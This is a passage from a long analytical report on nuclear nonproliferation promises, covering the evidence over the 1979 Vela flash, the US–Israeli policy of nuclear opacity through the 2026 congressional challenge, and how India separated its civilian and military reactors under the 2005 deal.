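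Van Middlesworth's first count of the October batch gave 0.67 ± 0.25 picocuries per gram, a possible trace by his own standards. De Geer and Wright estimate 1.9 ± 0.6 from a more detailed measurement of the same batch. French tests had produced readings of 100 to 1,000, and Van Middlesworth at first concluded that he had found no iodine-131. He changed his mind in February 1980, when he measured the samples again and the faint signal had disappeared, as iodine-131 would have by then.

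Specialists then argued over whether the signal stood out from random noise. Van Middlesworth put it at six standard deviations above the background, a Naval Research Laboratory scientist at five, and Harold Beck of the Energy Department at one. By February 1981 they had agreed on 3.1. De Geer and Wright combined the measurements of all three batches and got 3.2. Noise alone would produce a signal that strong about one time in a thousand.

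The weather is also consistent with a test. Government meteorologists calculated that air from the Prince Edward Islands would have reached southeastern Australia on September 26, when about 5 millimeters of rain fell on sheep country there. Only about a tenth of the iodine in that rain would have been left by October 22, which helps explain the weak signal. De Geer and Wright looked for other radioactive traces across the southern hemisphere and found none that supported the iodine evidence, though they argue that Australia's air monitors could have missed the cloud. The physical evidence of fallout therefore comes from a few dozen sheep thyroids tested at one laboratory.

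The White House panel gave this evidence little attention. Alvarez recalled in his memoirs that the panel had quickly dismissed the sheep data, the underwater sound and other supporting data. Panofsky later wrote that the detector used on the thyroids had no shielding, so even visitors' bags might have affected it. De Geer and Wright found that he had confused it with a different instrument in the same laboratory; the thyroid detector was shielded by four inches of lead.

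### Was it a nuclear explosion?

Many government specialists thought the flash was a nuclear test. The CIA put the probability above 90 percent, and scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia and contractors working for the Air Force reached similar conclusions. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations" and cited the underwater sound as evidence of a test. A study by his agency put the chance that a single meteoroid had caused the signal at less than one in a hundred billion. That figure is weaker evidence against the panel than it seems, because the panel had proposed a cloud of debris, which nobody had modeled.

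Some of the criticism is unfair to the panel. The Naval Research Laboratory delivered its full report on June 30, 1980, more than a month after the panel finished its own. Berman's team had briefed the panel before that and briefed it again in December. According to Muller, the panel then wrote a supplementary report on the sound and sheep evidence, but it too remains classified.

Newer evidence also points toward an explosion. A 2022 study of data from Nimbus-7, a NASA weather satellite, found a disturbance in the ozone layer about 17 minutes after the flash, and the disturbance appeared consistent with a shock wave, according to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*.

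A nuclear explosion is a much more likely explanation for the flash than a meteoroid. If a meteoroid caused it, the powerful underwater pulse at about the same time and the radioactive iodine downwind were both coincidences. Some caution is still warranted, because investigators searched a great many records, and a search that large will turn up some coincidences. For example, a radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere at about the right time, but the Naval Research Laboratory itself rejected any connection.

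### Was it Israel's?

The evidence on this promise is much thinner, and the main argument is by elimination. Weiss (2018), in *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal*, argues that the five recognized nuclear powers had no need for a small secret test, and that India, Pakistan and South Africa could not have carried one out where the flash occurred. Israel had the ability and, he thinks, a motive, perhaps to try out a nuclear artillery shell. Weiss worked on nuclear policy for the Senate at the time of the flash and has argued for years that it was an Israeli test.

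American officials first suspected South Africa, which had prepared a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. John Despres, then the CIA's national intelligence officer for nonproliferation, told the 2019 conference that South Africa did not have enough enriched uranium for the one device it had designed. Anna-Mart van Wyk, a South African historian, disagreed about the uranium but agreed that the country had no complete bomb to test. South Africa could still have helped Israel by providing ships or a location. South Africa sent Israel uranium, and Israel sent South Africa a little tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a bomb's yield. In 1977 Israel had assured Washington that it had never cooperated with South Africa on nuclear weapons, but it avoided questions about other nuclear cooperation.

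Several people have said or hinted that they knew of an Israeli role:

- Dan Raviv of CBS reported in February 1980 that Israel had carried out a test. He relied on a book manuscript that Israeli censors had banned and on Eliyahu Speiser, a member of Israel's parliament. Israel took away his press credentials.
- Anselm Yaron, who had run Israel's Jericho missile program, was visiting MIT that year. When Ruina told a seminar there that a test was unlikely, Yaron reportedly said "don't be too sure".
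- Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, said in 1994 that the flash came from a joint operation. ExplorersWeb's *Exploration Mysteries* notes that experts consider him unreliable.

These accounts are secondhand or impossible to check, and they conflict with others. Tyler Drumheller, a retired CIA officer, wrote that his sources had proved that South Africa tested a bomb of its own. Carter wrote in his diary on February 27, 1980, that American scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb at sea. His entry is good evidence of what he had been told, but not of what the scientists knew.

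No intercepted message has turned up either. Bobby Inman, who ran the National Security Agency, and John Deutch, then a senior Energy Department official, both denied that one existed. Israel has dismissed the claim that it was responsible, according to the NZ Herald, and South Africa denied any knowledge of a test in 1979. Israel is the best candidate, but the public evidence does not prove that it was responsible.

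Government files may hold more evidence. When Cohen and Burr wrote up the conference, the Navy had apparently located the Naval Research Laboratory's report and begun a declassification review. Researchers had been unable to find the panel's supplementary report, and analyses by the CIA and the Energy Department's laboratories remained secret.

### What a finding against Israel would have triggered

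If Carter had found that Israel had exploded a nuclear device, he would have triggered the two-year-old Glenn amendment. Weiss points out that even a president who wanted to waive its penalties would have had to face the issue.

Israel had also ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1964, so an Israeli nuclear test at sea would have broken a binding treaty as well as the private promise to Nixon. But the treaty has no inspectors, no penalties and no body to rule on violations. Other members could have protested, but little else would have followed automatically. The 1969 understanding was weaker still, since as far as is known Nixon and Meir never agreed on what would happen if Israel broke it.

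The political damage to Carter would have been far greater. Six months earlier he had brought Egypt and Israel together at the White House to sign a peace treaty, his main foreign policy achievement. Burr and Cohen argue that confirming an Israeli test could have unraveled the treaty. Even announcing a test without naming a culprit would have hurt him. Fairewinds' *Flash from the past* explains that such an announcement would have shown that the United States could not reliably police the test ban.

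### Did Washington prefer not to know?

The strongest form of this claim is that the White House set up the panel to cover up a test. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the investigative journalist Seymour Hersh reported that officials suggested a panel before anyone had noticed a problem with the signal. The declassified papers suggest a more innocent origin, because Garwin called for a skeptical review on October 18, eight days after the CIA's scientists had recorded that the sensors disagreed.

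The government's actions also make it unlikely that officials wanted to bury the matter. They made a real effort to find evidence. The Air Force flew one of its largest air-sampling operations in years, though it took several days to start, a delay Deutch called "chillingly bad". The CIA sent people to collect leaves that might carry fallout. In October Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, recommended confronting South Africa's prime minister.

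A weaker version of the claim, that Washington avoided awkward questions about Israel, is harder to dismiss. In 1977, two years before the flash, Carter told his staff to stop pressing Israel about its nuclear dealings with South Africa, and Smith warned that this could later expose the United States to charges of "indirect complicity". After the flash, officials drew up detailed plans for dealing with South Africa, but the first options paper did not name Israel. When Ruina passed on what Yaron had told him, two officials dismissed it as not credible enough to pursue. Weiss recalls a senior State Department official telling him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the flash a nuclear test.

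Muller was insulted by the suggestion that the panel had been under political pressure, and nothing in the public record shows that anyone told its members what to conclude. Despres told the conference that nobody needed to, because the government required more evidence before it would act than intelligence could supply, which was politically and diplomatically convenient. Press had limited the panel to technical questions and asked it to look for natural causes or a false alarm. A former weapons-laboratory analyst recalled asking Ruina, years later, why the panel had not assigned probabilities to the competing explanations. Ruina replied that his job had been to see "if there was any other explanation". Muller objected that the remark was glib and did not represent the views of the rest of the panel.

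Despres's account fits the record best. The government looked for evidence, but Carter did not have to act as long as respectable scientists could offer another explanation, even one they doubted. An accommodating power will often be in this position, because punishing a breach would damage a relationship it has chosen to protect. Carter faced no certification rule like the one Congress later wrote for Pakistan in the Pressler amendment. If he had needed to certify in 1980 that Israel had not tested a bomb, the panel's "probably not" would have been a weak basis, and his own diary entry would have made certification harder still.

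## Israel's promise not to declare and Washington's matching silence

Israel's promise not to declare that it has nuclear weapons is the easiest of the 1969 promises to monitor. A declaration works only if people hear it, so detecting one takes no satellites or inspectors. It is harder to say which words would break the promise.

### What would count as a declaration

According to Cohen and Perkovich, Israel's old promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons meant, after 1969, a ban on any public or visible act. Israeli governments still repeat the promise. Entous (2018) reports in the *New Yorker* article *How Trump and Three Other U.S. Presidents Protected Israel’s Worst-Kept Secret* that Israel also promised not to threaten to use its weapons.

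Israelis call the policy *amimut*, or opacity, and it has always allowed hints. A completely secret arsenal would deter nobody, so Israel needs its enemies to believe it has bombs, even though it will not confirm them. After American diplomats spotted the Dimona construction site from a helicopter, an Israeli official told them in 1960 that it was a "textile factory". The phrase is now a stock joke, according to CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used it in a speech on July 14, 2026, when he mentioned a meeting with the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. Most listeners probably understood the hint, but he did not confirm that Israel has nuclear weapons.

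Neither government is known to have defined a declaration in writing. Judging by their behavior, a statement counts as one only if it comes from someone who can speak for Israel and the Israeli government then stands by it.

### Why Washington kept quiet too

Kissinger's minimum aim in July 1969 was "to keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact". Confirmation by an American president would establish that fact about as well as confirmation by an Israeli prime minister, so the policy required Washington to keep quiet too. Nothing in the public record shows that Nixon explicitly promised Meir he would. The historian Avner Cohen told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal* (2026), that Israel could not have maintained opacity for decades without the United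 States.

The policy soon required officials to withhold what they believed. In the 1974 estimate, American intelligence agencies jointly wrote that "we believe that Israel already has produced nuclear weapons", citing Israel's large stocks of uranium, its work on enrichment and its investment in a costly missile that could carry nuclear warheads. The next year, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold*, the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb. Congress therefore passed the Symington and Glenn amendments in 1976 and 1977 without a public answer on whether Israel, one of the countries they might affect, had nuclear weapons.

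The estimate then got out by mistake. The Center for Public Integrity's *The 47-year-old nuclear elephant in the room* (2014) reports that the CIA released a four-page summary in 1979 to an environmental group that had requested it. John Despres, who was in charge of censoring the document, said that colleagues had misread his instructions and released parts he wanted withheld, and vice versa. Newspapers ran headlines about Israel's bombs, but the government did not confirm that they existed. When the CIA released the document again in 2008, the sentence about Israel was still there.

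Anyone can read what American intelligence concluded about Israel in 1974, but an American official may not repeat it. The silence now protects little information, but it prevents confirmation by a serving official, which would oblige other governments to respond.

### The presidential letters

Because the understanding had no agreed text, someone had to tell each new president about it. Cohen and Perkovich note that in 1977 Israel was worried enough about Jimmy Carter to ask Kissinger to brief him personally. After the 1991 Gulf War, when governments discussed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, Israeli officials began to want a firmer arrangement.

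They got a letter from President Clinton in 1998, as part of the terms on which Israel joined the Wye River talks with the Palestinians. Neither government has published it, and the descriptions differ:

- Former officials told Entous that Clinton promised that no future American arms control initiative would "detract" from Israel's "deterrent" capabilities.
- Cohen and Perkovich, relying on the Israeli journalist Aluf Benn, describe a commitment to be sympathetic to Israel's "strategic deterrence capabilities" and to consult Israel before starting such initiatives.

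A president who has promised only to consult can listen to Israel's objections and go ahead anyway. At the time, Israel was worried about Clinton's push for a treaty to end the production of bomb material, which might have capped its arsenal.

George W. Bush signed a similar letter, and Barack Obama signed an updated one in May 2009. Israeli officials had by then added language saying that Israel would "defend itself, by itself", so that nobody could offer American nuclear protection as a substitute for Israeli bombs. Donald Trump signed in 2017, though his aides had never heard of the letter when an Israeli delegation raised it at the White House that February. Earlier administrations' copies had gone to the archives, but the Israelis had kept theirs.

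Israeli officials read the letters as an effective pledge by Washington not to press Israel to give up its weapons while it faced existential threats. American officials told Entous that the letters were less categorical. In their view, the United States had only accepted that Israel would not disarm under current conditions in the Middle East. Cohen (2018), in *Time for Israel to Drop Nuclear Ambiguity*, adds that the letters convey their purpose only through hints and code phrases.

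The two readings would conflict if a president asked Israel to stop making plutonium but let it keep the bombs it has. Israel could object that the letters ruled out this kind of pressure. An American lawyer could answer that a freeze is not disarmament. Cohen and Perkovich argue that under some circumstances Israel could stop producing bomb material without weakening its deterrent. In 1968, Rabin and Warnke similarly left the meaning of "introduce" unsettled.

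Even routine American statements can cause alarm in Israel. In May 2009 Rose Gottemoeller, an assistant secretary of state, named Israel among four countries that the United States wanted to join the NPT. Israeli commentators spent a week debating whether Obama was about to abandon the understanding, although a Bush administration official had also named Israel in a speech to an NPT meeting in 2004. In July 2010, after another dispute over the treaty, Obama said in public that Israel had "unique security requirements" and that the United States would never ask it to undermine its own security. Entous reports that this statement echoed the secret letters.

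In the passages that have leaked, Clinton and his successors reassured Israel about American policy, but none of these passages repeats Israel's own promises not to test nuclear weapons or declare that it has them.

### What American officials may say

A former senior State Department official told the Center for Public Integrity that, under the rule, officials never say "flatly" that Israel has nuclear weapons. They may say that they assume or presume it, or that others have reported it. Obama was even more cautious when asked at his first White House press conference in 2009 whether any country in the Middle East had nuclear weapons. He said he did not want to "speculate".

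The rule rests on the classification system. The head of the federal office that oversees secrecy confirmed that "aspects" of Israel's nuclear status are classified but did not name them. The restriction generally applies to government employees with active security clearances, so former officials have been much freer to speak. Robert Gates, then a university president, told senators at his December 2006 confirmation hearing for secretary of defense that Iran had nuclear powers around it, including "the Israelis to the west".

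In 2013 James Doyle, an analyst at Los Alamos National Laboratory, published an article criticizing nuclear deterrence. It noted that nuclear weapons had not deterred Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973. Three of the laboratory's secrecy specialists found nothing secret in the article, but senior officials overruled them, censured Doyle, cut his pay and searched his home computer. The laboratory later fired him, though it denied that the article was the reason. Officials never identified the offending passage, but they cited a classification bulletin on foreign nuclear capabilities. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that Israel's was the only sensitive foreign program Doyle had mentioned, and was certain that this was the cause.

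The habit of silence has spread to places where it serves no diplomatic purpose. A former intelligence official recalled that in the 1990s a highly classified survey of foreign nuclear weapons programs did not mention Israel. Its readers had clearances and presumably needed to know which countries had nuclear weapons. The official complained and eventually got a brief reference added.

### Vanunu, Olmert and Eliyahu

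In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu leaked photographs of weapon components from Dimona to the *Sunday Times* of London, but as a former technician he had no authority to speak for Israel. Israeli agents seized him in Italy, and an Israeli court sent him to prison for 18 years, most of which he spent in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from traveling abroad and from having substantive contact with foreign journalists.

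The prosecution is good evidence that Israel wanted to keep the secret, though it would have had reasons to punish him even without a promise to Nixon. It also made his story more believable, since governments rarely imprison people for 18 years over invented claims. The United States continued to say nothing.

A remark by Prime Minister Ehud Olmert is a harder case, because no Israeli had more authority on the subject than he did. In an interview on German television on December 11, 2006, he named Israel alongside America, France and Russia as countries with the kind of weapons that Iran was "aspiring to have". On the *Israel's bomb* page of the blog Arms Control Wonk, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis said Olmert had in effect confirmed that Israel had the bomb. But Olmert's office denied that he had meant this, and he returned to the usual formula the next day. The remark was therefore a slip,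 though an unusually informative one. It did no lasting damage to the American side of the bargain, since Obama signed his letter less than three years later.

In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, Heritage Minister Amichai Eliyahu told a radio interviewer that dropping a nuclear bomb on the territory was "one of the possibilities". Eliyahu had no responsibility for Israel's weapons, and Netanyahu disowned the remark and suspended him from cabinet meetings. On Entous's version of the terms, the remark was a worse lapse than Olmert's, because Eliyahu had talked about using a bomb as well as having one. It still fell short of a declaration. American officials kept their official silence afterward, and in 2026 they were still declining to say whether Israel had nuclear weapons.

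Israel has kept this promise, since no Israeli government has stood by a statement that the country has nuclear weapons. Israel can withdraw any careless remark, and the United States has every reason to accept the withdrawal, so in practice only a deliberate announcement would break the promise. Washington has been stricter with its own employees than with Israeli politicians. As far as is known, it has never penalized Israel for a politician's remark, but Doyle lost pay over an article that mentioned Israel's arsenal in passing.

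### The challenge of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, with the stated aim of keeping it from getting a nuclear weapon. In March, Iranian missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad, near Israel's main nuclear research center. The strikes caused no radioactive incident but exposed gaps in Israel's air defenses.

Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees, asked about Israel's nuclear capability at a public hearing on March 25. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, answered, "I can't comment on that specific question". On May 4, Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, calls the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy. Cohen told the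 Post that people had not dared to do this before.

The letter, which the Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro (2026) published in full, contains 11 questions and asked for answers by May 18. The lawmakers wanted to know:

- what warheads and launchers Israel has, and how much plutonium Dimona makes
- whether Israel had told Washington what would lead it to use nuclear weapons, or promised not to use them
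- what the administration planned to do if Israel considered using them
- what radioactive harm Americans in the region might suffer if Iran struck Dimona again
- which rules had stopped DiNanno from answering.

They also asked Rubio to rescind any policy that kept officials from discussing the subject. Even so, they referred to Israel's "potential" weapons program and said the country "may possess" nuclear weapons.

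Some administration officials were also worried, and one spoke of "a low boil of unease", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They had been discussing whether Israel might use nuclear weapons more readily than Washington had assumed, for example if missiles overwhelmed its air defenses and killed unusually large numbers of civilians. Israel has no public doctrine on nuclear use, so these officials had little basis for judging when it would use nuclear weapons, unless Israel had told them privately.

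The lawmakers also tried to remove a legal reason for silence. They wrote that if disclosure raised problems under American nonproliferation law, they were ready to help solve them through legislation, and cited the Hyde Act as a precedent. The Symington and Glenn amendments punish certain nuclear trade and nuclear explosions, but not possession of a bomb, so an admission alone should not stop American aid. *Rubio: ‘Most of the World Assesses’ That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, 2026) is therefore only partly right in arguing that ambiguity has let presidents send aid to Israel without worrying about the Symington amendment.

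But an admission would raise awkward questions about the 1979 flash and where Israel got its materials. According to CNN, American officials found in the mid-1960s that a Pennsylvania plant was missing hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium, which some intelligence officials believed had gone to Israel. An exemption would let Congress settle the legal consequences in advance. Castro's group proposed no conditions for Israel, although India had to accept some in return for its exemption.

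The State Department replied, "We refer you to the Government of Israel for your questions about Israel's capabilities." When Rubio testified on June 3, Castro called this answer bizarre and asked him whether Israel had nuclear weapons. Rubio said "most of the world assesses that they do". He added that Israel had never acknowledged it and that, as "a feature of our foreign policy", the United States did not discuss it that way either. He called Castro's concern about Israel's red lines fair and offered to say more in a classified setting, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Does Israel have nukes?* (2026), which carried Al Jazeera's report.

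CNN called this perhaps the frankest public assessment by any American diplomat. Rubio's tone was frank, but he followed the old rule. He attributed the judgment to "most of the world", as the former official had said one must, and did not give his own government's view. More unusually, he admitted that the silence is a policy.

The dispute had changed little by late November. A State Department spokesman told CNN that the department does not comment publicly on reports about "specific platforms and postures". According to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026), a Turkish account of Castro's interview with the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, he complained that the administration still refused to share even basic information about Israel, though it briefed Congress on other countries' programs. He said he would keep trying in the next Congress, including with the tools available to the majority.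 Those tools include control of hearings and subpoenas, which the 30 members who signed the letter lacked because they were in the minority.

Some pressure to abandon opacity also comes from Israel. In June the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, published an argument for moving promptly but gradually from ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure" to deter Iran and the armed groups it supports. If an Israeli government did this, it would deliberately break the 1969 promise.

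### Does the silence do any good?

The main argument for silence, made by Cohen and Perkovich, is that an openly acknowledged arsenal would push Israel's neighbors to seek bombs of their own. Gary Samore, who advised Obama on nonproliferation, told the Center for Public Integrity much the same, as did the political scientist Matthew Kroenig in comments to CNN in 2026. A government can more easily explain to its public why it has no bomb if it can treat Israel's as a rumor.

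But silence did not stop Israel's neighbors from pursuing nuclear programs. The Stimson Center's *How Israel’s Nuclear Monopoly Affects Proliferation in the Middle East* identifies balancing Israel as a prime motive for nuclear efforts by Egypt in the 1960s, Libya from the 1980s and Syria in this century. Libya and Syria are better evidence than Egypt because they acted while Israel and the United States were keeping silent, whereas Egypt's effort began before the Nixon–Meir understanding. More countries might have tried, or tried harder, if Israel had announced its weapons. In 2008, however, the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that the perception of an Israeli arsenal mattered more to Israel's neighbors than the reality, which suggests that their military planners would learn little from official confirmation.

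Castro and his colleagues argue that silence makes nonproliferation policy in the region incoherent, because Washington presses Iran and bargains with Saudi Arabia while refusing to discuss Israel. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer for the Middle East, wrote that the world sees the policy "as not just a double standard but living a lie". Speaking openly would end the lie but not the double standard, because the United States would still tolerate in Israel what it opposes in Iran. The lawmakers' Saudi example also does little to support their argument. They quote Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman saying that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did, which is a reason to worry about Iran's program, not Israel's silence.

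The complaint that Congress is uninformed is much stronger. Even if public confirmation would alarm Israel's neighbors, that does not justify withholding the answers from legislators in a classified briefing, especially when American forces are fighting alongside Israel. Castro told the Post that he could accept some of the answers in a classified setting, but he would not be satisfied with a closed briefing on whether Israel has a nuclear weapons program at all.

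## India's separation of civilian and military reactors

India's main promise in 2005 was to divide its nuclear industry into civilian and military parts and permanently open the civilian part to IAEA inspectors. Israel's reactor, by contrast, was closed to American visitors after 1969. Outsiders can check most of India's promise because India named the facilities and gave dates. But India also decided which facilities were civilian, so it could keep to the whole schedule without giving up anything its weapons program needed.

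### How India drew the line

India's weapons program grew out of its research on nuclear power, and the two shared sites, staff and fuel plants. This history would make them hard to divide, according to *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, the Ministry of External Affairs' separation plan, which Prime Minister Singh presented to parliament in March 2006.

The choice of civilian facilities was "solely an Indian determination". Under the plan, India classed a facility as civilian if it judged it irrelevant to its weapons program. The main test was whether inspections would harm national security. India could also keep a facility that did no military work off the civilian list if it stood inside a larger military site. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service thought this rule suggested that the plan did not really aim to separate facilities. Supplying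 electricity to the public grid did not make a reactor civilian.

American negotiators spent months urging India to make its list of civilian facilities comprehensive. They reportedly cared most about the fast breeders, a type of reactor that can make large amounts of weapon-grade plutonium, but India refused to open those to inspection. They had more success with how long inspections would last. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states can add facilities to their inspection lists and remove them at will, and India had hoped for the same freedom. The Bush administration insisted on permanent inspections because the NPT forbids the United States to help any country outside those five make nuclear weapons, and India agreed to inspections "in perpetuity".

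The table shows where the main facilities ended up.

| Facilities | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2 and Rajasthan 1–2, power reactors from the United States and Canada | Already under inspection |
| Kudankulam 1–2, power reactors that Russia was building | Inspections already due under the contract with Russia |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2 and Narora 1–2, Indian-built power reactors | Newly open to inspection by 2014 |
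| Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2 and Kaiga 1–4, Indian-built power reactors | Outside |
| Two fast breeders at Kalpakkam | Outside |
| CIRUS and Dhruva, which made plutonium for weapons | CIRUS to close in 2010; Dhruva outside |
| Enrichment plants and submarine fuel | Outside |
| Reprocessing plants | Outside, except one at Tarapur, for part of the time |
| Heavy-water plants | Three called civilian but not open to inspection; three outside |
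| Fuel factories at Hyderabad | Some open to inspection by 2008 |

The Bush administration defended the plan on the grounds that it covered nearly two-thirds of India's power reactors, 14 out of 22. That figure is accurate but makes the plan look more extensive than it was, because six of the 14 would have had inspectors without any deal. The bargaining was over the other 16 reactors, which India had built or was building itself. India opened eight of them to inspectors and kept eight closed. The closed reactors had a larger combined capacity, 2,350 megawatts against 1,760.

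All 16 are heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium. Operators can refuel them while they are running, so they are well suited to making plutonium for weapons.

### The reactor India chose to close

Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water under a 1956 contract that limited the water to peaceful uses. In November 1970, American officials gave India's Atomic Energy Commission a note warning that they would consider it a breach to use CIRUS plutonium even in a "peaceful" explosive. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

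The US government never settled whether this broke the contract. In November 2005 the State Department told the Senate that the debate had been inconclusive, because nobody was certain that the American heavy water had helped make that particular plutonium and because the United States and India had no shared understanding of "peaceful purposes". The United States and Israel had a similar problem with the meaning of "introduce".

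Canada suggested a remedy in December 2005. If India declared CIRUS civilian and opened it to inspectors, it would finally honor its original promise. India offered to shut the reactor down instead, although it had finished a six-year overhaul only in 2003. It closed CIRUS in 2010, on schedule, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page on India. (The panel is a group of independent experts who track the materials used in bombs.)

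CIRUS was the only producer of weapon plutonium that India gave up under the deal. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated that the reactor could make about 9 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for nearly two bombs. But India kept the plutonium CIRUS had already made, which the paper estimated at 234 kilograms by 2006, minus whatever India had used in tests and research. India could also build a replacement, since the plan sets no limit on new military reactors. It reportedly plans to build one near Visakhapatnam with two and a half times the power of CIRUS.

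### Did India keep to the schedule?

*An Overview of Important Features of India's Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)*, by Ramakumar, a retired official of India's Department of Atomic Energy, gives the date India offered each facility for inspection. The planned dates come from Rajaraman's *The India-US Nuclear Deal and its Implications for Indian Nuclear Capability*.

| Reactor | Planned date | Date India offered it |
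|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 5 | 2007 | October 19, 2009 |
| Rajasthan 6 | 2008 | October 19, 2009 |
| Rajasthan 3 and 4 | 2010 | March 9, 2010 |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 2012 | December 3, 2010 |
| Narora 1 and 2 | 2014 | December 12, 2014 |
| Kakrapar 3 and 4 | None | September 11, 2017 |
| Kudankulam 3 and 4 | None | May 7, 2018 |

India missed the deadlines for placing Rajasthan 5 and 6 under safeguards because the political fight in New Delhi had delayed the whole deal. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in May 2009. India met its later deadlines, placing the Kakrapar reactors under safeguards two years early and the Narora reactors 19 days early.

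India followed the plan less closely for other facilities. It offered six fuel plants at Hyderabad in October 2009, a year late, and a spent-fuel store at Tarapur in December 2012, three years late. Under the plan, India also promised a similar store at Rajasthan and the fuel core of Apsara, an old research reactor. Neither has its own entry on Ramakumar's list. India may have covered them another way, for example as part of a neighboring reactor, but the list doesn't show this.

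The count of 14 reactors also includes Rajasthan 1, the small Canadian reactor, which was in an extended shutdown while India assessed whether it was worth repairing (Rajiv 2018).

None of the delays was serious, and the plan set no penalty for a missed date.

### The American certification

The 2008 law that approved the 123 agreement barred American regulators from licensing nuclear exports to India until the President certified that India's safeguards agreement was in force and that its declaration of facilities did not differ materially from the separation plan. The law allowed for safeguards having started later than planned. President Obama certified both conditions in February 2010.

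At that point India had brought only eight of the 14 reactors under the new agreement, and six of those would have had inspectors anyway. The certification therefore covered India's paperwork more than its conduct. The law didn't require another certification after the schedule ended in 2014, whereas the Pressler amendment had required a new one on Pakistan every year.

In the Hyde Act, Congress asked for annual reports on how India was carrying out the deal. When President Bush signed the act, he said he would interpret its reporting rules in line with his constitutional power to protect sensitive information. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave Congress less able to judge whether the agreement was working.

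### Reactors built since

The plan listed only reactors that were running or under construction in 2006. India also promised to open all future civilian reactors to inspection, but kept "the sole right to determine such reactors as civilian". Burns, the State Department official who led the negotiations, acknowledged that India could build more reactors for its weapons program, though he expected most of the growth to be civilian.

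So far he has largely been right. The two new reactors at Kudankulam are Russian, so inspections were always likely. The two at Kakrapar are better evidence of India's choices because they are of Indian design. In May 2017, *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism* (Ahmed 2017) counted four new 700-megawatt heavy-water reactors as additions to India's uninspected capacity. Four months later, India offered the two at Kakrapar for inspection.

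India has a steady practical incentive to open new power stations to inspection, because it may use imported uranium only in inspected reactors and must fuel the rest from its own mines. The wording of the separation plan does not provide such an incentive. The incentive weakens if Indian mines produce plenty of uranium.

The other two reactors in Ahmed's count, Rajasthan 7 and 8, are not on Ramakumar's list, which ends in May 2018. The separation plan would allow India to keep both out of inspection, which would raise the capacity of its uninspected heavy-water reactors by about 60 percent.

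Ramakumar says that more than 76 percent of India's nuclear power generation is now under inspection, up from 65 percent in 2014. He seems to have counted the full capacity of the four reactors India offered for inspection in 2017 and 2018, some of which it was still building. He is right, though, that the number of inspected power reactors on his list had grown by four while the number of uninspected ones had not.

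### Civilian but uninspected

Robertson and Carlson argue in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* that India's separation plan produced three groups of facilities: civilian ones with inspectors, military ones without inspectors, and civilian ones without inspectors. They also argue that outsiders cannot see how the groups overlap. Their main example is the large breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which India describes as a research step toward commercial power stations but has not opened to inspectors.

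Some of the other gaps in inspection are harmless. India declared nine research institutes civilian, including a cancer hospital, but said that inspecting them would be irrelevant. The three civilian heavy-water plants matter a little more because India's plutonium-producing reactors need heavy water. However, even a comprehensive safeguards agreement would not put such plants under inspection, because they contain no uranium or plutonium.

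The reprocessing plant at Tarapur is a more serious problem. India accepted inspections there only in what it called "campaign" mode, meaning only while the plant is handling fuel from inspected reactors. After a campaign ends, the plant can separate plutonium from uninspected fuel, so it can serve both the civilian and military programs.

India's agreement with the IAEA allows other movements of this kind, and the details depend on what inspectors may legally check. Robertson and Carlson warn that some civilian facilities may add to India's uninspected stock of weapons-usable material while complying with the agreement. *India's Nuclear Safeguards* (Carlson, 2018) describes an "unverified grey zone" between civilian and military material and concludes that inspectors cannot rule out that India's military benefits from inspected material.

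Ramakumar rejects this criticism. He says the disputed provisions are standard for this type of agreement, and that inspected and uninspected facilities had operated side by side in India for decades. He notes that the IAEA concluded every year that the items under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use. Those conclusions answer a charge that India stole inspected plutonium, but Carlson objects to help that the rules permit. To address this, Carlson and Robertson propose that India give up the right to use inspected items to make uninspected material. They also want permanent inspections at the most sensitive civilian plants.

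### How much plutonium stayed outside

The eight uninspected heavy-water reactors could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol*. Reactor-grade plutonium is awkward to use in bombs because it contains more plutonium-240. Power stations leave fuel in the reactor for a long time to get as much energy from it as possible, and during that time some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 makes up more than 22 percent of the plutonium in these reactors' normal spent fuel, compared with about 5 percent in weapon-grade material. It emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too soon, and the bomb may then explode with only a few percent of its intended force.

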